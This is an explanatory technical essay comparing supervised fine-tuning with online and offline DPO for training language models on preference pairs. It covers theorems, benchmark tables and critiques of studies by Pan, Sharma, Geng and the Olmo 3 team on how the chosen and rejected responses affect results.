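At β = 0.1 the exponents are about 0.91 and 0.09. In the earlier comparison of end points, SFT reached the chosen responses' frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Online DPO would end very close to these, at 0.41, 0.30 and 0.29. But at the same β, DPO with rejected responses from the frozen reference model gave the third response a probability of 97%.

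### Why ordinary DPO does not meet the conditions

For the match to hold, the rejected responses have to come from the current model. In offline DPO, they come from another model or an older version. If they come from the reference model, the average downward push on them cancels exactly at the first step but not afterwards. Suppose training has moved the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while the rejected responses still follow the old probabilities. The average downward push now changes the three scores in proportion to +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the same direction the model has already moved. Old rejected responses therefore amplify the changes training has made, which is how offline DPO can go past the distribution of the chosen responses.

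The two responses must also be independent. In the more usual kind of online DPO, the model writes both responses and a judge picks the better one. Bad responses are then more common among the rejected ones than in the model's overall output, so the pushes against them don't cancel. So the theorem doesn't cover Tajwar and colleagues' on-policy DPO. It also doesn't cover the iterative training that Kim, Bai and colleagues recommend, in which each round generates new preference data and updates the reference model.

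Pan and colleagues also require a small β, but the approximation is accurate only when $h$ is small. At $h = 1$, the straight line gives a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.27. At $h = 2$, it gives 0 instead of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the margin has to grow by 20 to reach $h = 2$, which is quite possible for a response of several hundred tokens.

The mathematics doesn't require strong chosen responses, but the training is of little use without them. If online DPO amounts to imitation, the quality of those responses limits what the model can learn.

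Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an older method, comes close to meeting all these conditions and still seems to improve on SFT. It takes its chosen responses from an SFT dataset and has the model write the rejected ones. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already trained with SFT on the same dataset. One round raised the average score on six benchmarks by 2.66%, with a gain of more than 10% on GSM8K, and a second round added 1.32%.

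More SFT on data the model had already learned would probably not have achieved the same result. Yet the paper proves that SPIN stops improving only when the model matches the dataset's distribution, which is also SFT's target. One difference is that SPIN samples its rejected responses once per round and trains on them for two passes. These responses go out of date as the model changes, so training on them can push the model further than SFT would.

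### The test on an 8-billion-parameter model

Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had been through SFT but no preference training. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, excluding any the model had seen during SFT. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model sorted into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. Online DPO used the best tier as its chosen responses, and "continual SFT" trained on the same tier.

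The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which offline DPO paired the best response with the worst.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Continual SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
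| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Offline DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT and online DPO gave similar results, as the theorem predicts. They were even closer on Open Assistant 2, where SFT scored 18.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 19.0. Online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets, but nearly always by less than a point. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether this small lead is real.

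Pan and colleagues don't compare continual SFT with offline DPO, but they report scores for both. The two are less than a point apart on AlpacaEval 2, while offline DPO leads by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval, 5.1 on TruthfulQA and 0.9 on GSM8K. With Open Assistant 2, offline DPO leads on every benchmark except GSM8K. Its lead there is larger than before on AlpacaEval 2 (20.9 against 18.7) but smaller on MMLU (62.8 against 60.4), IFEval and TruthfulQA.

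The training setups are similar enough for the comparison to be informative. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same best-tier responses and a batch size of 32. The peak learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for SFT and half that for DPO, with no search over either rate. DPO made two passes over the data with β = 0.1, and the appendix lists no separate number of passes for SFT.

Offline DPO's lead on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA probably comes from the worst-tier responses it trained against, rather than from SFT's higher learning rate or lack of an anchor. Online DPO used the same loss, learning rate, β and chosen responses as offline DPO, but it scored close to SFT. The only intended difference between the two DPO methods was the source of the rejected responses. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have missed offline DPO's lead.

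### Varying one response at a time

In the offline experiment, Pan and colleagues also tested other pairings on UltraFeedback. Some runs kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, while others kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
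| Best over medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the score by 10.7 points, while replacing the high-tier rejected response with the worst raised it by only 2.9. Yet the average reward model score changed more for the rejected responses (5.3 points) than for the chosen ones (4.0 points). Per point of reward, improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval 2 score about five times as much.

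Pan and colleagues say that results show no steady trend as the rejected response gets worse, which is true on Open Assistant 2. On UltraFeedback, however, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval rise at every step. All four runs with the best chosen responses also beat continual SFT on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, whichever tier the rejected responses came from.

Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the quality gap. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. In two pairs of these datasets, the chosen responses are identical and only the rejected ones differ. Quality is again the reward model's average score, so less negative is better.

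| Quality of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 (same responses) | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 (same responses) | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses, with the chosen responses kept identical, added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Improving the chosen responses, with the gap held roughly constant, added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. This is good evidence that making a rejected response even worse brings little benefit on this benchmark.

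But every dataset in this experiment still had rejected responses. The results show how much the quality of the rejected response matters, but they don't show whether training needs one at all. Testing that would require an SFT run on the same chosen responses, which Pan and colleagues didn't include for these six datasets.

The explanation relies on the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$, which determines the policy DPO converges to. If a response is very rare among the chosen ones, the ratio is close to zero for most choices of $\pi_l$, so making the response more common among the rejected ones changes little. The exception is a response that is even rarer among the rejected ones. If it makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses and 0.01% of the rejected ones, the ratio is 10, and a small β magnifies it enormously.

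The source of the rejected responses may matter more than their quality. Pan and colleagues rebuilt a tenth of the best-over-low pairs using responses sampled from the starting model. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, compared with 35.8 for continual SFT, although the chosen responses had the same average quality as before. GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were weaker, the same change added about two points on AlpacaEval 2.

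### Copying a stronger model instead of asking for its judgment

A developer can use a stronger model to write answers or to judge them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using about 46,000 prompts. A common recipe at the time was SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, followed by DPO on preferences from GPT-4. For most base models, this beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than ten points on the original AlpacaEval.

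SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well as or better than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts followed by DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4. This held for every base model tested, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek models, and also when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and judged the pairs, DPO added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of preference training had come from GPT-4 being a better source of training data than GPT-3.5.

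Comparing SFT on GPT-4's answers with DPO on GPT-4's preferences doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected responses, because the two methods were trained on different text. The runs in which GPT-4 both wrote answers and judged them come closer. Sharma and colleagues first ran SFT on a tenth of the prompts, then paired GPT-4's answer to each remaining prompt with one from the resulting model. If GPT-4 usually preferred its own answer, a tie with SFT is unsurprising, because the pairs were then much like the ones in Pan and colleagues' theorem, except that the model's answers were not refreshed during training.

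The hyperparameter tuning favored SFT, which had a choice of three learning rates and, for some models, up to nine passes over the data. DPO had one learning rate, one β and three passes. But the same model labelled the preference pairs and judged the final outputs, which should have helped DPO.

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible actions. The teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher earned more reward than learning from preferences between pairs of the student's own actions, because those pairs contained almost no good actions to reinforce. The simulation is sound, but it doesn't match their language-model experiment, in which every pair contained an answer from the teacher.

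They also found that the base model mattered more than the model that wrote the responses. Mistral 7B scored 71.1 after training on preferences over its own responses and 68.5 after training on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45.0 with its own responses and 47.6 with Mistral's.

Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI feedback. People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, so the answers they write may be worse than the ones they prefer. For a language model, writing an answer can even take less compute than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them.

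### More recent comparisons

Those experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. Later studies have compared SFT and DPO on shared chosen responses, with mixed results.

SFT did better than DPO in code completion. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fill in a missing line of code. The chosen response was the line a developer had written, and the rejected response was a version of it in which a GPT-5-series model had deliberately made one mistake, such as calling a method that doesn't exist. SFT on the developers' lines did about as well as ORPO, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. On a benchmark of such mistakes, SFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of exact matches by 18.8 points.

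DPO's failure is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that, when two responses differ in one word, DPO tends to make the shared text after that word less likely. The chosen line is also a strong target for imitation because it is the correct continuation by construction.

DPO also did worse than SFT in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which tested whether models still follow instructions when the prompt changes slightly. The rejected responses were failed attempts by Llama-3.3-70B. The paper suggests that these responses still satisfied some of the instructions, so lowering their probability may have discouraged correct behavior too.

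In two studies of reasoning, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in most cases. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained models to reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from its final answers, then trained students on the reconstructions. When the DPO and SFT models used the same chosen examples and training settings, students trained on the DPO model's reconstructions scored 2.4 to 16.7 points higher across five benchmarks. However, matching the settings doesn't guarantee a fair test, because SFT and DPO often work best at very different learning rates.

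*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trained several small models on a teacher's correct solutions. DPO matched or beat SFT for most of them, but it left Gemma-2-2B near its starting accuracy and fell behind SFT for LFM2.5-1.2B with one of the two teachers. These two models had given the chosen solutions the lowest probability before training. In such cases, the paper recommends a round of SFT first, so that the model is more likely to write correct solutions before DPO begins.

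SFT has the clearest advantage over DPO when the chosen responses are much better than what the model can write. *Olmo 3* found that SFT did worse than DPO when the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already been trained on.

### SFT as learning an implicit reward

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT and DPO are closely related because both learn an implicit reward. They begin with imitation learning, where the aim is to match an expert's behavior without drifting far from a reference model. They show that this is equivalent to finding a reward under which the expert does well. For one way of measuring the mismatch, the problem for a single prompt becomes

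$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the expert's average reward. The second, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the best value that any model could achieve on the RLHF objective with this reward. Without it, the problem would have no solution, since raising every reward would always help. Substituting the implicit reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, cancels the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ and leaves

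$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model never changes, so maximizing this expression is the same as SFT.

The derivation also helps explain Pan and colleagues' theorem. The gradient of $\beta \log Z(x)$ equals the average gradient of the reward over the model's own responses. SFT therefore raises the reward of the chosen responses relative to that of the model's current responses. Online DPO makes the same comparison using responses sampled from the model.

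SFT and offline DPO are still not interchangeable, because they can produce very different models. Wang and colleagues emphasize that both methods search among models that are optimal for some reward, but this condition excludes almost no models. Any model with the same possible responses as the reference model is optimal for the reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, including one that gives only bad answers.

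The derivation also has a gap. It measures mismatch by total variation distance, for which the reward must stay between −½ and ½, but Wang and colleagues drop this limit. Without it, the objective requires an exact match with the expert, so the penalty on drift can't affect the solution. They notice that the penalty disappears from SFT and propose a lower learning rate as a substitute.

To test that proposal, they ran SFT on the chat dataset UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Lowering the SFT learning rate for Mistral-7B from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score only from 5.7 to 6.7 after SFT, but from 15.6 to 21.5 after DPO. Llama-3-8B improved less, from 17.3 to 19.4 after DPO. Compared with the lower learning rate, a variant of SFT that keeps a form of the penalty gave Mistral a slightly lower score after SFT (6.2) but a higher one after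 DPO (23.1), so a model's score after SFT is a poor guide to how well DPO will work on it.

DPO added many points after SFT in all of these runs. The two stages used different data, though, so the gains can't show whether DPO would beat SFT on the same pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tried alternating the two methods, with each dataset split into four parts. The length-controlled score rose to 8.1, 11.9 and 13.3 after the first three DPO stages, but each following SFT stage lowered it back to about 5. The last DPO stage brought no improvement. They conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. The data may cause part of the conflict, since UltraChat's answers could differ in style from UltraFeedback's preferred responses. Alternating SFT and DPO on the same chosen responses would separate the effect of the data from that of the objectives.

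## When the preferred responses are no better than the model being trained

In the comparisons so far, SFT on the chosen responses did best when those responses were better than what the model could write. Copying them makes less sense once the model can write equally good ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that preference pairs can still improve the model, because the quality gap between two responses, which they call the delta, can be enough to learn from even when SFT on the chosen response makes the model worse. If they are right, developers could improve a model on tasks for which nobody can supply better answers than the model's own.

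### Pairs written by weaker models

Geng and colleagues first built a version of UltraFeedback without strong responses. They dropped every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. This removed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, rated 1091, while the two models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were rated 1103 and 1176. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

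| Training | 3B model, average | 8B model, average | 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B model, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 |

DPO raised the larger model's score by only 0.6 points, but SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it by 7.8. The search over settings may exaggerate the damage from SFT, since even the lowest SFT learning rate was higher than the highest DPO one. A lower SFT learning rate would have made the drop smaller, but the model would also have learned less, so it's hard to see how SFT could have produced a gain.

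Arena ratings measure the quality of a model's typical answer, so some of the chosen responses may still have been better than what Llama would have written for the same prompt. Geng and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments that controlled quality more tightly.

### Counting bold headings

In the first, they defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Each prompt ended with a request for bolded sections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the training responses. It was told exactly how many headings to include in each, and a program checked the count. Before training, the same model wrote an average of 5.9 headings for new prompts.

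| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, equal pairs | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the model's number of headings toward three. DPO on pairs that preferred the same kind of response over one with two headings increased the number to 81. The controls rule out a general effect of DPO or of the training text, because pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing and reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings.

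The model reached 81 headings by ruining its answers. In the example Geng and colleagues print, the count rises from 5 to 89 because the trained model puts almost every word in bold. The preferred response in every training pair had more headings than the rejected one, and no pair contained a response with too many. A real preference dataset can have the same defect for length, politeness or any other feature that judges like in moderation.

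SFT on responses with nine headings also produced more than nine on average, though a perfect imitator would have written nine. A few responses that keep adding headings can raise the average a lot, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact counts.

The formula for DPO's end point cannot fully explain this result, because no response in these pairs had more than three headings. The model must have extended the trend through its shared parameters.

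### The model's own answers against a weaker model's

The second experiment used general quality instead of a countable feature. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most likely next token. These answers became the chosen responses for its own training, so none of them was better than what the model could already produce. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family generated the rejected responses.

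The average score started at 63.9. SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO raised it to 64.3. When Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs, so that DPO favored the smaller model's answers, the score fell to 63.2.

A gain of 0.4 points could be noise on its own, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because seven of the eight benchmarks improved and Geng and colleagues chose the settings using only one of them, GSM8K. The pattern also fits Won and colleagues' analysis, in which DPO can still learn when the chosen responses come from the reference model, but SFT can't.

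### A full training run without a strong model

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at the scale of Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For Tülu 3's preference data, strong models with up to 72 billion parameters answered about 270,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced both responses in each pair. A small model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, with no judge comparing them.

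| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Rejected model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The best small-model data matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the originals. The lead of 0.4 isn't meaningful because the 63.4 comes from the best of five random seeds.

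Qwen 3B is "weak" only on average, and its performance relative to Tülu-3-8B-SFT varies widely by task. It scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also led on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. The gains from DPO were largest on those three benchmarks, so part of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a stronger teacher.

GSM8K gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 0.5B scored 66.2 and 39.2 on it, both well below Tülu's 76.0. DPO on their answers still raised Tülu to 79.8. With the Llama pair, whose chosen model scored 75.7, DPO raised Tülu to 81.5.

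Geng and colleagues read through the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs and found no single feature that separated the larger model's responses from the smaller model's. In some pairs, only the larger model got a math problem right. In others, its response was more detailed, or included reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer.

Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched those based on model size on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where it scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. The gains don't depend on DPO's reference model, since SimPO, which doesn't use one, reached 62.4 on the Tülu checkpoint.

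The recipe made the model easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training). Resistance on three jailbreak tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the Qwen 3B pairs, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu data. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so on this skill the preferred responses came from the worse model. This can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was harder to jailbreak. They suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, also contributed.

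### Why a difference can help when neither answer does

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary the input falls. A classifier is defined by a direction in $d$-dimensional space. Its error rate is the angle between its direction and the correct one, divided by 180 degrees, so a classifier with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees away from the correct direction.

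A student learns from two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, of which the first is more accurate. For each input, the first teacher's label is the chosen response and the second's is the rejected one. Training raises $\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)$ at a constant rate, without DPO's shrinking weight. When the teachers agree on a label, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

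$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

A two-dimensional example shows how this can help. The first coordinate measures agreement with the correct direction, and the second measures error. If the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and all three err toward the same side, their directions are about (0.81, 0.59) for the student, (0.59, 0.81) for the better teacher and (0.31, 0.95) for the worse one.

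Imitating the better teacher adds its direction to the student's, giving (1.40, 1.40). This is 45 degrees off the correct direction, so accuracy drops to 75%. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the better one's gives (0.28, −0.14). This cancels most of the error the teachers share, and the remainder has the opposite sign to the student's error. Adding this difference to the student's direction gives (1.09, 0.45), and accuracy rises to about 88%.

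The general condition compares the useful part of the difference with its harmful part. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be their errors, meaning the parts of their unit-length directions that are perpendicular to the correct one. A small step improves the student if

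$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers reinforces mistakes the student already makes. Neither side requires the teachers to be as good as the student.

In high dimensions, randomly drawn errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero and most pairs of teachers meet the condition. For teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy and a student with 80%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least nine in ten random pairs would help the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

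Training also has to stop in time, because the loss doesn't limit how far the student moves. A student that trains for too long ends up pointing along the difference itself, a direction that is only about 57% accurate in this example when errors are independent.

The theorem shows that contrast can work, but it doesn't explain why imitation fails. If all the errors were independent, SFT on the better teacher's labels would also help, provided it stopped early. Independent errors partly average out, so the best blend of an 80% accurate student and a 70% accurate teacher is 81.8% accurate. SFT passes through that blend before falling to 70%. Under the same assumption, contrast could reach at most 80.2%.

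The two-dimensional example, in which the errors overlap, is closer to the language-model results. Language models trained on similar text may well share many mistakes, with the weaker models making them more often. But Geng and colleagues didn't measure how much their models' errors overlap, so this reading of the experiments is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used the method in *Olmo 3*, released in late 2025. Geng and Ivison both worked on the model, so this work extends their earlier experiments to a new setting but is not an independent replication.

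Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Few open models did this at the time, so it was hard to collect a wide range of responses for a judge to compare. The team instead took every chosen response from Qwen3-32B and every rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, with both models in their reasoning mode. Starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared DPO on the pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses. The average covers ten benchmarks, six of which appear below. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

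| Model | Average | MMLU | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 88.8 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 55.8 | 27.2 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Starting SFT model | 70.3 | 76.1 | 45.1 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
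| DPO | 72.9 | 75.5 | 48.4 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, including IFEval, where it did slightly worse than SFT.

The Olmo team suspects that SFT failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already seen, which included more than two million examples, many with reasoning by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1. But the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, which scored almost 13 points above the model being trained, so they were not weak in Geng and colleagues' sense. SFT could also have failed for other reasons, such as a different mix of prompts or a style of reasoning that clashed with the one the model had learned. The result is good evidence that DPO can help where SFT on the same responses hurts, but weaker evidence about training on poor responses.

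DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after DPO. A thousand steps of reinforcement learning, in which programs and judge models scored the model's answers, raised these averages to 71.9 and 74.1. DPO alone therefore did better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and the extra stage only narrowed DPO's lead from 2.6 points to 2.2. Each figure comes from one run.

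The DPO model solved AIME problems that the SFT model rarely or never solved, so DPO did more than make the model more consistent at problems it could already solve now and then. The models attempted each problem up to 32 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even with 32 attempts, the DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, the team also tested pairs in which both responses were good. They updated an older recipe with a better judge and a stronger pool of models. The new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old ones. Always including some responses from weak models raised the average to 56.3. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring response, which changed only the rejected side of each pair, raised it to 57.4.

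Training only on pairs that preferred Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's gave a score of 57.6, and mixing them with the judged pairs gave 60.4. But a model learns every consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses, including accidental ones. Qwen3-32B tended to write longer answers, so in the chat data the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

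### Where a wider gap stops helping

A positive gap isn't always enough. To find out how large a gap a model needs, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers then trained a separate copy of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair's dataset.

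Wider gaps gave better results up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Both those data and the Qwen 3B pairs had gaps beyond that point, which helps explain why they performed alike. The dataset with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, the only chosen model far below the student, did worse than its gap would predict.

Two datasets made the model worse than no preference training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. Both responses became less likely during these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop did the harm, because both responses were much better than what Tülu could write. A small quality gap between the responses also means that more pairs have the better one labeled as rejected. The experiment can't separate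 the two explanations, and both could apply to the Olmo pairs from uniformly strong models, which also gave disappointing results.

The amount of training also matters. The Olmo team found that scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and that more pairs could lower them. AIME scores were still rising at that point. This fits the logistic-regression proof's caveat about stopping in time, and the best stopping point seems to depend on the task.

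### Does the quality of the chosen response still dominate?

Developers had reason to think that poor chosen responses were useless. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argued that DPO is more sensitive to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and proposed discarding pairs with a poor chosen response during training. In 2025, Pan and colleagues similarly found that improving the chosen response raised AlpacaEval 2 scores far more than worsening the rejected one. But a strict filter on chosen responses could have discarded most of the pairs that Geng and colleagues found useful.

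Pan et al. and Geng et al. both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model doesn't explain the conflict, but their experiments differed in almost every other way.

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of quality differences | five responses per prompt, ranked by a reward model | models of different sizes |
| Effect of SFT on the chosen responses | large gain on AlpacaEval 2 with the best responses | gain only when the chosen model was stronger than Tülu |
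| What they held fixed | the chosen responses, the rejected ones or the average gap | the prompts, while both responses changed together |
| Main measure | AlpacaEval 2 | average of eleven benchmarks |

The most telling difference between the two studies is the effect of SFT. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best responses nearly tripled the model's AlpacaEval 2 score, so replacing those responses with poorer ones took away something the model could have learned. Geng and colleagues were mostly interested in responses that the model could gain little from copying, where only the contrast between preferred and rejected responses could help.

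When Pan and colleagues widened the gap without changing the chosen responses, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by only about one to three points. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' curve if most of those gaps were already wide enough, but nobody can check that directly because the two quality scales have no common unit. Both sets of results also suggest that very poor chosen responses limit what DPO can do. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 1.5B's answers produced the smallest gain. When Pan and colleagues paired low-quality responses with the worst ones on Open Assistant 2, AlpacaEval 2 rose slightly but IFEval fell from 74.3 to 66.5.

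Studies disagree about whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that it made little difference. But for each model that supplied chosen responses, they reported only the best result across the models that supplied rejected ones, so their comparison doesn't hold the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses fixed. The choice of measure may also hide an effect. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, better chosen responses at a similar gap added seven to nine points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about one to three on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. An eight-point gain on one benchmark raises an average of eleven benchmarks by only about 0.7 points.

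Even on AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen responses doesn't limit how high the trained model can score. The Tülu checkpoint scored 36.5 after training on Pan and colleagues' best-over-worst pairs and 36.1 after training on Geng and colleagues' Qwen 3B pairs, though Qwen 3B itself scores only 17.8. Geng and colleagues used more prompts and tuned their settings more carefully, which probably helped.

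Their version of DPO also constrained the model less. It divides each response's log-probability by its length and uses a β of 5 or 10. For a 700-token response, this is equivalent to a β of about 0.01 in the ordinary loss, a tenth of what Pan and colleagues used. A smaller β lets the model move further past the chosen responses, so the balance between imitation and contrast may depend on β as well as on the data.

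Pan and colleagues' theory is consistent with both findings, because their argument that rejected responses matter little applies only to kinds of answer that are rare among the chosen ones. Two models from the same family probably make many of the same mistakes at different rates. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then depends heavily on the rejected model, and DPO can favor answers that the better model gives more often than the rejected model, even if the student already gives them more often than the better model does.

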